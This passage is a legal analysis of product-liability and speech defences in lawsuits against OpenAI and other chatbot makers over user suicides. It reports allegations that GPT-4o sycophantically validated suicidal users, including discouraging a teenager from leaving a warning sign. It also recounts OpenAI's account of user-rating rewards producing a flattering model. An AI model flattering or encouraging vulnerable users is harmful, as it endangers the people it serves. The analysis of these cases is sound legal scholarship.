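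Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid these precedents by attacking the way a company delivered its content. A family sued Netflix over a series about suicide, alleging that Netflix's recommendation system had pushed the show on vulnerable children. The judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the alleged harm came from the show itself. Another suit, *Angelilli v. Activision*, alleged that the game Roblox was addictive. The judge thought that calling the game "addictive" just meant it was engaging, and that speech is still protected when it is effective.

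The strongest reason to extend this protection to chatbots is to prevent government censorship. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without it the government could ban chatbots that criticise the government. EFF also argues that chatbot output can reflect expressive choices by both developers and users. But TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a *Garcia* brief that a language model's output is not speech because a statistical process generates it without human intent.

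Conway's doubts about whether the output is speech look hard to defend. Goldman calls stringing words together the definition of speech, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling on this point. Readers still have an interest in getting information when a machine composed it. But speech can create liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station ran a contest that sent listeners racing across the city for cash prizes, and someone died on the road. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

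A chatbot also differs from a song in a way that helps the plaintiffs. CBS had released the music in *McCollum* to the general public, but a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die. That makes it easier to show that the reply was likely to cause harm. It doesn't make it easier to show intent, since no developer wants its users to kill themselves. If courts apply the *McCollum* test to chatbots unchanged, most of these suits will fail.

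### When the design is a tendency to write certain things

The plaintiffs therefore need courts to see their claims as being about design. The state judge in the social media cases accepted this for features like endless scrolling, and compared them to the paper in a volume of sonnets. These features allegedly kept children compulsively using the platforms, regardless of what the videos were about. Other people also made the videos, which made it easier to consider the platform separately from its content.

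The same software that is alleged to be defective also produces the chatbot's words. Goldman thinks the line between any app's defects and its ideas is "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about *Garcia*. If a conversation counts as a design problem because the design made it possible, then every conversation does, and none is left in the category of "ideas or expressions" that Conway meant to exclude.

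A court could draw a more useful distinction in at least two ways. It could ask whether the defect depends on what a conversation is about, or whether fixing the defect would change what the model writes.

| Alleged defect | Does it depend on the subject of the conversation? | Would fixing it change the model's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | No | No, unless children get a different model |
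| No limit on session length | No | No |
| Human-like persona | No | Yes |
| Sycophancy | No | Yes |
| Encouragement of suicide | Yes | Yes |

Under both questions, age checks and session limits look like design, and encouragement of suicide looks like content. The answers differ for sycophancy. A model can flatter someone about a business plan, a religious revelation or a poem, so the tendency doesn't depend on any particular idea. But the developer can reduce it only by making the model write different things.

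It seems better to treat sycophancy as part of a model's design. Engineers can measure how often a model agrees with false statements across thousands of conversations, just as they could check how often the pharmacy software in *Hardin* cut out a warning. The developer can also change how often the model does this by adjusting what it rewards in post-training. A court can find that a model agrees too readily without taking sides on any subject its users discuss.

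The argument about remedies still has force. The Supreme Court has held since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a damages award can restrict speech, even if no judge orders the speaker to change what they say. A developer that must pay whenever its model agrees too readily will train it to disagree more, and some users will get replies they don't want. Judges may accept that result in a conversation about suicide but not in one about politics.

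A recent complaint against OpenAI combines allegations about content with allegations about design. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. Under *Winter*, a publisher that sold the boy a book with much the same ideas would not have been strictly liable. But the suit also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he said he was thinking of suicide, and that it complied when he asked to schedule posts to appear after his death. Those allegations concern what the software did or failed to do, so a jury could accept them without deciding whether Stoic philosophy is dangerous.

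Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others, according to the National Law Review. This makes it harder for a plaintiff to trace a reply to a particular design decision, and harder for the developer to describe that reply as something it wanted to express. A developer can more plausibly claim the model's general character as its own expression, since it chooses that character deliberately, but the plaintiffs call that same character the design.

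Goldman also objected to claims about missing age checks, which otherwise look like the easiest to classify as design claims. He argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages, which weakens his objection, at least for sexual material.

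### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

The coordinated ChatGPT cases may produce the next important ruling. They began in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. In November the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also brought *Garcia*, filed seven more suits and asked for one judge to hear all eight. In five of the cases the user had died, and in the other three the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had caused them to develop delusions. All eight concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

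OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court granted it in February 2026, by which time four more cases had joined. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over, so OpenAI could not yet challenge the complaints. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and by August the suits also named Microsoft as a defendant, MLex reported. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including Habib's. By 1 December the total had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal.

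No ruling on a demurrer had been reported by early December, so nobody knows how Schulman will decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service", but that label won't settle much by itself. In the social media cases, the plaintiffs pointed out that the companies called their own platforms "products", and the state judge gave that no weight.

Schulman could follow the state judge in the social media cases and allow only negligence claims, or assess ChatGPT's features one at a time as Gonzalez Rogers did. He could also accept the plaintiffs' allegation for now and wait for evidence. The plaintiffs expected OpenAI to raise a First Amendment defense too. Four of the original eight suits include a partial answer to that defense, because they also rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. But that law covers only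 deliberate acts, so the plaintiffs would again face the problem of intent.

### If only negligence is left

Losing strict liability would hurt the plaintiffs less than it might seem. A developer that has to pay for its negligence still has a reason to take care. In the earlier example, safety work became worthwhile at a lower payment rate under negligence than under strict liability. The plaintiffs would also keep their right to demand internal documents.

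Plaintiffs limited to negligence claims would lose some advantages, though. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer was careless. Companies further up the supply chain would also be harder to hold liable. Garcia could sue Google as the maker of a defective component, but under negligence alone she would have had to show that Google itself had failed to take reasonable care.

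The developer's own test results would become more important. If they show that a model often encouraged delusions, releasing it unchanged looks careless. That gives the developer a reason to fix the problems it finds, but may also discourage it from looking for them. Negligence law limits this effect by holding people responsible for what they should have known. To apply that rule to a chatbot, a jury must be able to tell which tests a careful developer would have run, and there is no settled practice to compare against.

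Negligence law also limits who can sue. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. If courts treat chatbots the same way, developers won't pay for schools' costs, however careless the developers have been.

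The First Amendment is a bigger threat to the plaintiffs than the argument that ChatGPT is a service. If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but a successful speech defence would defeat that claim too. The defence would probably succeed first against claims about what the model writes. Developers would then still have a legal reason to improve their age checks, but little legal reason to make the model less sycophantic.

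## How a court decides that a model's design is defective

A plaintiff who persuades a court to treat a chatbot as a product still has to show that its design was defective. As of January 2026, courts had not adopted a general theory of what makes a chatbot defective, according to Mondaq. California judges will have to start from rules developed for cars and construction machinery.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California considered an accident involving a high-lift loader, a machine that raises lumber to the upper floors of buildings. Ray Barker, who had driven the loader only a few times, was lifting a load on sloping ground when it began to tip and his co-workers shouted at him to jump. Falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts testified that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that brace a machine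 against the ground. The maker blamed Barker for using the loader on steep terrain and said that seat belts would have made it harder to escape.

The jury found for the maker, 10 to 2. The Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which made the plaintiff's case too hard to prove. The court set out two tests instead, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

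### What an ordinary user would expect

The consumer expectations test requires little proof. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a sharp turn threw a bus passenger from her seat. She had no expert witness, only her own testimony and photographs showing no bar within reach to hold. The court held that this was enough to go to a jury. When the test applies, the maker can't respond with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits, so a chatbot developer couldn't use such evidence to argue that a safer model would have been worse for millions of other users.

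The court limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule broke both ankles when a skidding car hit her Camaro. She argued that the front wheel had collapsed and crushed the floor into her feet. The court held that ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should perform in a crash like that. It reserved the test for cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a product fell below minimum standards of safety, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight.

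The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows how risky it is to rely on this test alone. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her new Tesla with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. At trial she gave up the risk-utility test and argued only that people don't expect a toddler to be able to drive a car. The court accepted that this might be true, but reasoned that most people injured by a product didn't expect to be, so surprise alone can't prove a defect. Harcourt lost before the jury could consider the case.

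Kristie Carrier's June 2026 suit against OpenAI could go either way under this test. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, killed herself in July 2025 after months of confiding in GPT-4o, then her default ChatGPT model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, Alice told it about 41 times in a year and a half that she was having suicidal thoughts. When she rejected a suggestion to call a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed that such lines can "feel downright dangerous". Later it wrote that in her position it would probably feel "maybe this is just the end".

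People don't need an engineer to tell them that a product shouldn't write that to a suicidal person. But GPT-4o also gave Alice a crisis number, told her to reach out to someone and wrote that it would not help her die. Most people have never thought about what a chatbot should do after a user has rejected every hotline, and OpenAI could cite *Harcourt* on that point. Carrier's lawyers have also made their argument harder than necessary by alleging that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", although the conversations they describe are about suicide and a troubled relationship.

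The consumer-expectations test seems most promising when a transcript shows a model plainly praising a suicide plan or helping to carry it out. Claims about a tendency that developed over months, such as sycophancy, will probably have to pass the risk-utility test.

### Weighing a design's risks against its benefits

*Barker* lists five factors jurors may consider under the risk-utility test: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users. Jurors may use hindsight, and they judge the product rather than the maker's conduct. Some of Carrier's most dramatic allegations therefore matter mainly to her negligence claims. For example, she alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google announced a competing model.

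Courts in many other states use a longer list from a 1973 article by John Wade, a law professor whom the *Barker* court also quoted. Wade's seven factors are:

1. How useful the product is to its user and to the public.
2. How likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be.
3. Whether a safer substitute would meet the same need.
4. Whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive.
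5. Whether users could avoid the danger by being careful.
6. Whether users are likely to know about the danger.
7. Whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

The third factor would help a plaintiff who can show that a rival chatbot does the same jobs with fewer harmful replies. The fifth, the user's ability to avoid harm by taking care, normally helps the maker. It helps the maker less in these cases because a person in a mental health crisis may be unable to take much care.

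The two sides' chances also depend on who has to prove what. In California, under *Barker*, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must justify the design. The court put this burden on makers because they know most about the feasibility and cost of other designs. According to a 2010 appeal ruling quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, the plaintiff must first show that they were using the product in a foreseeable way and that its design, or a missing safety device, frustrated their ability to avoid injury. Carrier's lawyers use almost the same words about Alice.

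The Restatement (Third) instead requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, and the difference can decide a case. In the California Court of Appeal's *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), the trial judge let the jury decide whether the design was defective even though the plaintiff had not presented her evidence about alternative designs. In a state that follows the Restatement, she would normally have needed it. Carrier's complaint alleges only that safer alternatives "were feasible". That may be enough to begin a case in California, but jurors anywhere will want to know what OpenAI should have built instead.

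### The GPT-4o rollback

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described replacing a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. The company said it trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

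OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the new version.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if users liked the model.

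OpenAI already had a less sycophantic version of the same model and could switch hundreds of millions of users to it in a day. It had also identified the training choices that probably made the difference. This is unusually good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Plaintiffs in car cases have to propose a hypothetical design or compare the car with a competitor's.

The rollback also provides some evidence of what users would lose with the safer design, since those in the trial had preferred the flattering version. OpenAI could count their enjoyment as a benefit of the flattering version. But in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human raters, so that answers look better without being better. A jury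 could reasonably give little weight to users' ratings if those ratings helped cause the problem.

The rollback is of limited use in Alice's case. She died more than two months after OpenAI restored the earlier version, and that version may also have been flawed. Carrier cites an example of sycophancy in which GPT-4o took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother on 21 April, three days before the flawed update began. If the earlier version was already too sycophantic, the rollback shows that OpenAI could adjust how sycophantic the model was, but not what a safe model would look like.

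### Other designs that OpenAI could have used

A better comparison for Carrier may be the ChatGPT that Alice used in March 2024. When she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it suggested talking to someone she trusted, calling a helpline, considering therapy and making a safety plan. Her lawyers call that reply appropriate, and they say much the same about a reply from GPT-4o in January 2025. But both replies followed fairly direct statements, and the later conversations were longer and more emotional. To make a fair comparison, an expert would have to run the older model on those later conversations.

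An expert could also run a competitor's model on the same conversations. Soule's experts made a similar comparison with the Ford Mustang, whose frame limited how far back a loose wheel could travel. General Motors replied that the Mustang's layout didn't suit the Camaro and wasn't clearly safer in every kind of crash. It added that at least one newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's design. A chatbot developer could reply that its rival's model handles suicidal users better but refuses too many harmless questions. Published evaluations that score several models on the same conversations would help settle such disputes, provided they also measure how each model responds to harmless questions.

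The alternative to the human-like persona is a model that is polite but doesn't claim to have feelings or offer companionship. GPT-4o told Alice that it would "sit in the darkness" with her, and in her last conversation it said it remembered what had happened. It often ended its replies by inviting her to continue. OpenAI can change this behavior through post-training or, more crudely, through the system prompt. Some users would lose something they value, and a lonely person might find a colder reply hurtful. The loss looks small if the model stops making false claims about remembering events, but larger if it stops showing ordinary warmth.

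Memory is harder to judge, because Carrier objects both to what OpenAI stored and to its failure to act on that information. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and turned on by default, allegedly kept details of Alice's relationships, medical history and suicidal thoughts. One alternative is to leave memory off unless the user asks for it, or to stop it from storing intimate details. Leaving it off is clearly feasible, because ChatGPT worked without the feature before September 2024, though users would have to repeat themselves more often. The opposite alternative is to keep the details and use them to notice when someone is getting worse. This might have done more for Alice, but it would mean closer surveillance of everyone else. OpenAI has said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

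The last allegation is that ChatGPT never cut off a dangerous conversation. According to Carrier, OpenAI already had classifiers that scored every message for risk in real time, and it blocked some image requests automatically. If that is right, OpenAI will find it hard to dispute that it could have cut off dangerous conversations too. Its better argument is that cutting people off would do more harm than good.

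Carrier wants the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods, to build in refusals that users can't get around, to display warnings and to accept quarterly audits. She also wants OpenAI ordered to delete models built from conversations with vulnerable users. None of these measures would specifically require OpenAI to make its models less sycophantic, although sycophancy is central to her account of why Alice died. A verdict that sycophancy was a defect would still give OpenAI a financial reason to reduce it.

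### How many false alarms are acceptable?

An automatic cut-off is the easiest of these designs to quantify. Suppose that the user is at real risk of suicide in 100 out of a million conversations, and that a classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The cut-off would interrupt 80 conversations with users at risk and about 5,000 others. Fewer than 2% of the classifier's alarms would be correct, because so few of the conversations involve a real risk.

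Let V be the value of catching someone at risk and C the cost of interrupting someone who isn't. If running the classifier costs almost nothing, the benefits of adding it are larger than the costs when:

80V > 5,000C

A catch therefore has to be worth more than about 62 times the cost of a wrong interruption. A catch is worth less than a life, because many people at risk would have survived anyway and the interruption won't save all of the others. The next table uses $10m as the value of preventing a death. This and all the other figures are hypothetical, and they show how the result depends on what happens after a flag.

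| Response to a flag | Share of catches that prevent a death | Value of a catch | Cost of a wrong interruption | Total benefit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline number | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $80,000 | $5,000 |
| Have a trained person read the chat | 1 in 500 | $20,000 | $50 | $1.6m | $250,000 |
| End the conversation | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $200 | $800,000 | $1m |

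On these figures, a chatbot with no response would fail the risk-utility test, because showing a hotline number or having someone read the chat would be worth the cost. Ending the conversation would not be worth the cost if each wrong interruption costs $200, but it would be if that figure fell below $160. At $100, for example, the total cost of ending conversations would fall to $500,000. However, if being cut off makes people at risk feel worse, ending the conversation could cause deaths, and no reduction in the cost of false alarms would justify it.

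The developer can also set the classifier to flag fewer conversations. Suppose it then catches only 60 of the 100 people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 conversations. Ending the flagged conversations would bring a benefit of $600,000 and cost $200,000, at the same $200 per wrong interruption. A plaintiff who can't justify one version of a safeguard may therefore be able to justify another.

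Using a person's history might help even more. If 50 of 10,000 conversations with users who have talked about suicide before involved real risk, a classifier with the original error rates would catch 40 of them and wrongly interrupt about 50 others, close to one false alarm for each true case. The real ratio would probably be worse, since people who often write about suicide will set off more false alarms. Still, the benefit of using history is a good reason to treat Alice's forty-first mention differently from her first.

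Nobody has reliable figures for how often interrupting a conversation prevents a death. This uncertainty hurts the developer in California and the plaintiff in a state that follows the Restatement (Third). Jurors may also struggle to weigh the benefits and harms of interruptions evenly, because they will hear a great deal about one person who died and may never hear from anyone whose conversation a classifier would have interrupted needlessly.

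### Can a court judge a model that nobody fully understands?

Some developers may argue that these tests don't work for language models. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the likely objection that a reply is hard to trace to a particular design decision. If an expert can't find the faulty part, a jury couldn't compare it with a safer one. The output is also partly random, so the same message might get a harmless answer the next time.

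A plaintiff can sometimes prove a defect without identifying the faulty part. The *Barker* court said that plaintiffs relying on the consumer expectations test can often use circumstantial evidence, even when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific defect. Failures in other units of the product can also be evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed experts to testify about gear boxes from two other accidents, because those gear boxes and the plaintiff's were made of the same aluminium and had allegedly failed in the same way.

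An expert can collect much better evidence about a chatbot. Suppose the expert gives the released model the same conversation 1,000 times and it encourages suicide in 40 replies, while an earlier version does so in 5. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so it would show that the earlier version was safer in that conversation, even if nobody could explain how either model works. It would also suggest that the choice of version was probably responsible for any given harmful reply, because 35 of the 40 would not have occurred at the earlier version's rate.

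An AI model's failure may be easier to reproduce than a car crash, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model. In *Soule*, a salvage dealer had thrown away the crushed floor panel and resold the repaired car before trial, so the experts worked from photographs, simulations and a single bracket. To reproduce a model's failure, the plaintiff would need the copy as well as the system prompt, the stored memories and the full conversation, since a test without them might give a different result. The developer holds much of this, so the plaintiff will depend on discovery and on the developer not deleting it.

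The objection is partly right. Every model will occasionally produce a terrible answer, so producing some doesn't prove a defect. The expert might also choose the one conversation in which the earlier version happens to do better. A convincing study would need many conversations chosen in advance, including ordinary ones to check that the safer version is still useful. Jurors would then have to decide whether the reduction in harm justifies any loss of quality, as they do in cases about cars.

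The difficulty of explaining a model may even hurt its developer in California. The *Barker* court put the burden of proof on makers because they understand their products better than injured people do. Even if a developer doesn't understand its model either, it has the model, its training records and the money to test it. According to Carrier's complaint, a California statute also prevents a company that developed an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

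### Later fixes as evidence

After a death, a developer may change its model in a way that would have made the death less likely. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually keeps the jury from hearing about such a change, because the plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence or a design defect. The committee that wrote the rule reasoned that making a product safer isn't an admission that it was defective before, because people learn from accidents. It also thought companies might hesitate to improve their products if the improvements could be used against them.

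The rule has an exception if the developer disputes that a precaution was feasible. The judge may then let the plaintiff use the later change to prove that it was. A developer that wants to keep the change from the jury may therefore have to concede that it could have made the change earlier. That concession would help a plaintiff who has to prove a reasonable alternative design, though the developer could still argue that the alternative was worse overall.

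The rule also covers only changes made after the injury. OpenAI's rollback came more than two months before Alice died, so the rule wouldn't exclude it from a case like hers. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the rollback, so in a federal case about his death the rollback would count as a later fix.

Both families sued in state court, however, and California's rule is narrower. Section 1151, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, excludes later fixes only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault*, the plaintiff was a passenger in a vehicle that plunged into a canyon. Three years later, the maker switched the gear box from aluminium to iron. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury could hear about the change, because strict liability doesn't require proof of negligence or culpable conduct. *Strict Liability Cases*, a treatise section,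 calls *Ault* the leading case, and many states follow it.

Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects the evidence as well as the claims. If strict liability survives, California jurors may hear about safeguards that OpenAI added after a death, but plaintiffs can't use those safeguards to prove negligence. Carrier has pleaded both claims, so a judge might have to tell jurors to consider the safeguards for strict liability and ignore them for negligence.

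It is unclear how well jurors would manage that. Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, tested the effect of such evidence in two invented cases, one about a staircase and one about a snowboard. Nearly 1,000 mock jurors took part, according to JD Supra's *If It Ain’t Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*. Instructions that explained the reason for limiting the evidence worked consistently better than simple ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* warns that the evidence can also lower damages, so a developer that expects to lose might want jurors to know that it fixed the problem.

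The *Ault* majority thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to avoid having an improvement used as evidence against it. Justice Clark, dissenting, argued that companies change products for many reasons and that jurors might treat any change as an admission of fault. He pointed to car makers, which make hundreds of changes to each new model. His point about jurors applies strongly to chatbots. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and most such changes are not evidence that the previous version was defective.

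But the majority was probably right about incentives, at least for a company as large as OpenAI. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback. Leaving a known danger in place would have exposed all of them to it, and knowing about the danger would have made later lawsuits much worse for the company. However, *The Exploding Pinto*, a Harvard teaching text, notes that there are no data on whether admitting later fixes as evidence discourages companies from making them.

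These rules may discourage openness more than they discourage repairs. Rule 407 excludes evidence of the fix itself, but its text doesn't mention a company's public explanation of what went wrong. In its account of the rollback, OpenAI disclosed that testers had noticed a problem, that its release process had no sycophancy test, and that it released the update anyway. Other developers could learn from that account, but plaintiffs' lawyers could also use it against the company. A cautious company might therefore fix its next model just as quickly but publish much less about why.

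## Foreseeable harm, causation and the user's own acts

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot's design was defective must still show that the defect caused the injury. In most of these cases, the injury followed a user's decision to kill himself or attack someone else. Developers argue that this decision caused the harm and that they couldn't have foreseen it. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind will probably depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

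### Duty, foreseeability and causation

A negligence plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. People generally have to avoid creating unreasonable risks for others, but they don't have to rescue someone from a danger they did nothing to create. The main exception is a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient. OpenAI helped to create the danger if ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal user, but it can argue that it was a bystander if ChatGPT only failed to alert anybody.

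When deciding whether there was a duty, a judge treats harm as foreseeable if this kind of carelessness is likely enough to lead to this general kind of harm. This doesn't require predicting who will be harmed, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will be suicidal, even if it can't tell which ones.

California jurors decide causation in fact by asking whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which normally means that the harm wouldn't have happened without it. The defect doesn't have to be the only cause. A victim's unusual vulnerability is no defense either, so a developer can't escape liability just because a healthier user would have ignored the chatbot.

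A superseding cause is a later act so independent and unexpected that it relieves the defendant of responsibility. But under §449 of the Restatement (Second), an act doesn't count as one if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a building's front door broken, for example, can't put all the blame on a burglar who walks through it. Plaintiffs can likewise argue that if a sycophantic model is dangerous because vulnerable people may act on what it writes, their doing so doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility.

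### Suicide as a superseding cause

California courts have been more reluctant to reason this way about suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 appeal, a widow alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The court let her sue, holding that people who intentionally cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, whatever the victim's state of mind.

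The court described a much narrower rule for negligence. A careless defendant is liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have stopped, the suicide is a superseding cause. The judges didn't need this rule to decide the widow's case, but other courts have since applied it. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a 14-year-old killed himself after a vice principal disciplined him over a student walkout. The Ninth Circuit rejected the family's negligence claim because nothing showed that he had acted on an uncontrollable impulse.

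This is probably the most dangerous precedent for the families suing OpenAI. A user who discusses his plans with a chatbot for months looks like someone who could have stopped, so the families would need psychiatric evidence that he couldn't, or a court willing to follow §449 instead. The rule on intentional harm won't help them much, since OpenAI didn't set out to distress anyone. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, one of the coordinated cases, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, alleges manslaughter as well as aiding suicide. Involuntary manslaughter doesn't require intent, but his family would still have to prove causation.

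Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979 after pastors at his church had counselled him. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, his parents argued that the pastors had a duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California held that they had no such duty, even though they knew he was at risk. The court distinguished the pastors from hospitals, which have patients in their care, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering help.

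OpenAI can cite *Nally* against a negligence claim that ChatGPT should have alerted somebody, but the decision is much less useful against a claim that ChatGPT made things worse. If the plaintiffs have only negligence claims left, duty law therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to change what a model writes than to add a crisis hand-off. The First Amendment weakens that incentive, because it gives the most protection to what the model writes. *Nally* matters less under strict liability, because a missing safety device can be a design defect even without a special relationship.

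### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself the following April. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), written for his parents by Jay Edelson and colleagues, claims strict liability and negligence for both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. No court has tested the parents' allegations.

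Within a few months, the parents allege, Adam was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2025) reported that, by the family's count, he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems detected 377 messages containing self-harm content. By March 2025 he was allegedly spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and 67% of his conversations included mental health themes. The system allegedly detected injuries in photographs he sent, but gave the last image, from the morning he died, a self-harm risk score of 0%. According to the family, OpenAI never stopped a conversation with Adam, although it automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

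The 377 messages are strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable but weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew, because a classifier can flag a message that no employee reads. Courts have not yet settled to what extent a company "knows" something that only its software has recorded.

The family also blames two changes to OpenAI's published rules for its models:

| Date | What OpenAI's rules provided | What the family alleges |
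|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard", encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI removed the refusal rule to increase engagement, five days before launching GPT-4o |
| 12 February 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations" and don't encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content, two months before Adam died |

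The family reads the 2022 rule more broadly than its wording supports. A person who writes that he feels suicidal isn't necessarily asking for content that promotes suicide. The instruction to stay in the conversation also has a reasonable purpose, since a blunt refusal could hurt someone who has just asked for help. But the family has a good point about how the rules worked together, because a model that must never leave the conversation has fewer ways to respond when its own replies are making things worse.

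Adam allegedly went from a few dozen chats a day in January, before the February change, to more than 300 in April, with ten times as many messages about self-harm. The timing fits the family's theory, but the increase could also be explained by his condition getting worse for other reasons. Publishing new rules also doesn't retrain a model, so the family would need OpenAI's training records to show that GPT-4o's behaviour changed when the rules did.

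The plaintiffs' best evidence on causation may be a single exchange. Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If a jury believes that he would otherwise have left the sign and that his family would have seen it, it could conclude that a different reply might have saved his life.

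### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam had also written that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them.

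The family's own filing supports part of this, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, though he might have, since he had survived those years. The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI took reasonable care, but they also count against it because they suggest that its model detected the danger more than 100 times.

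Both sides have so far shown the public only part of the record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted only some of the transcripts to stay sealed.

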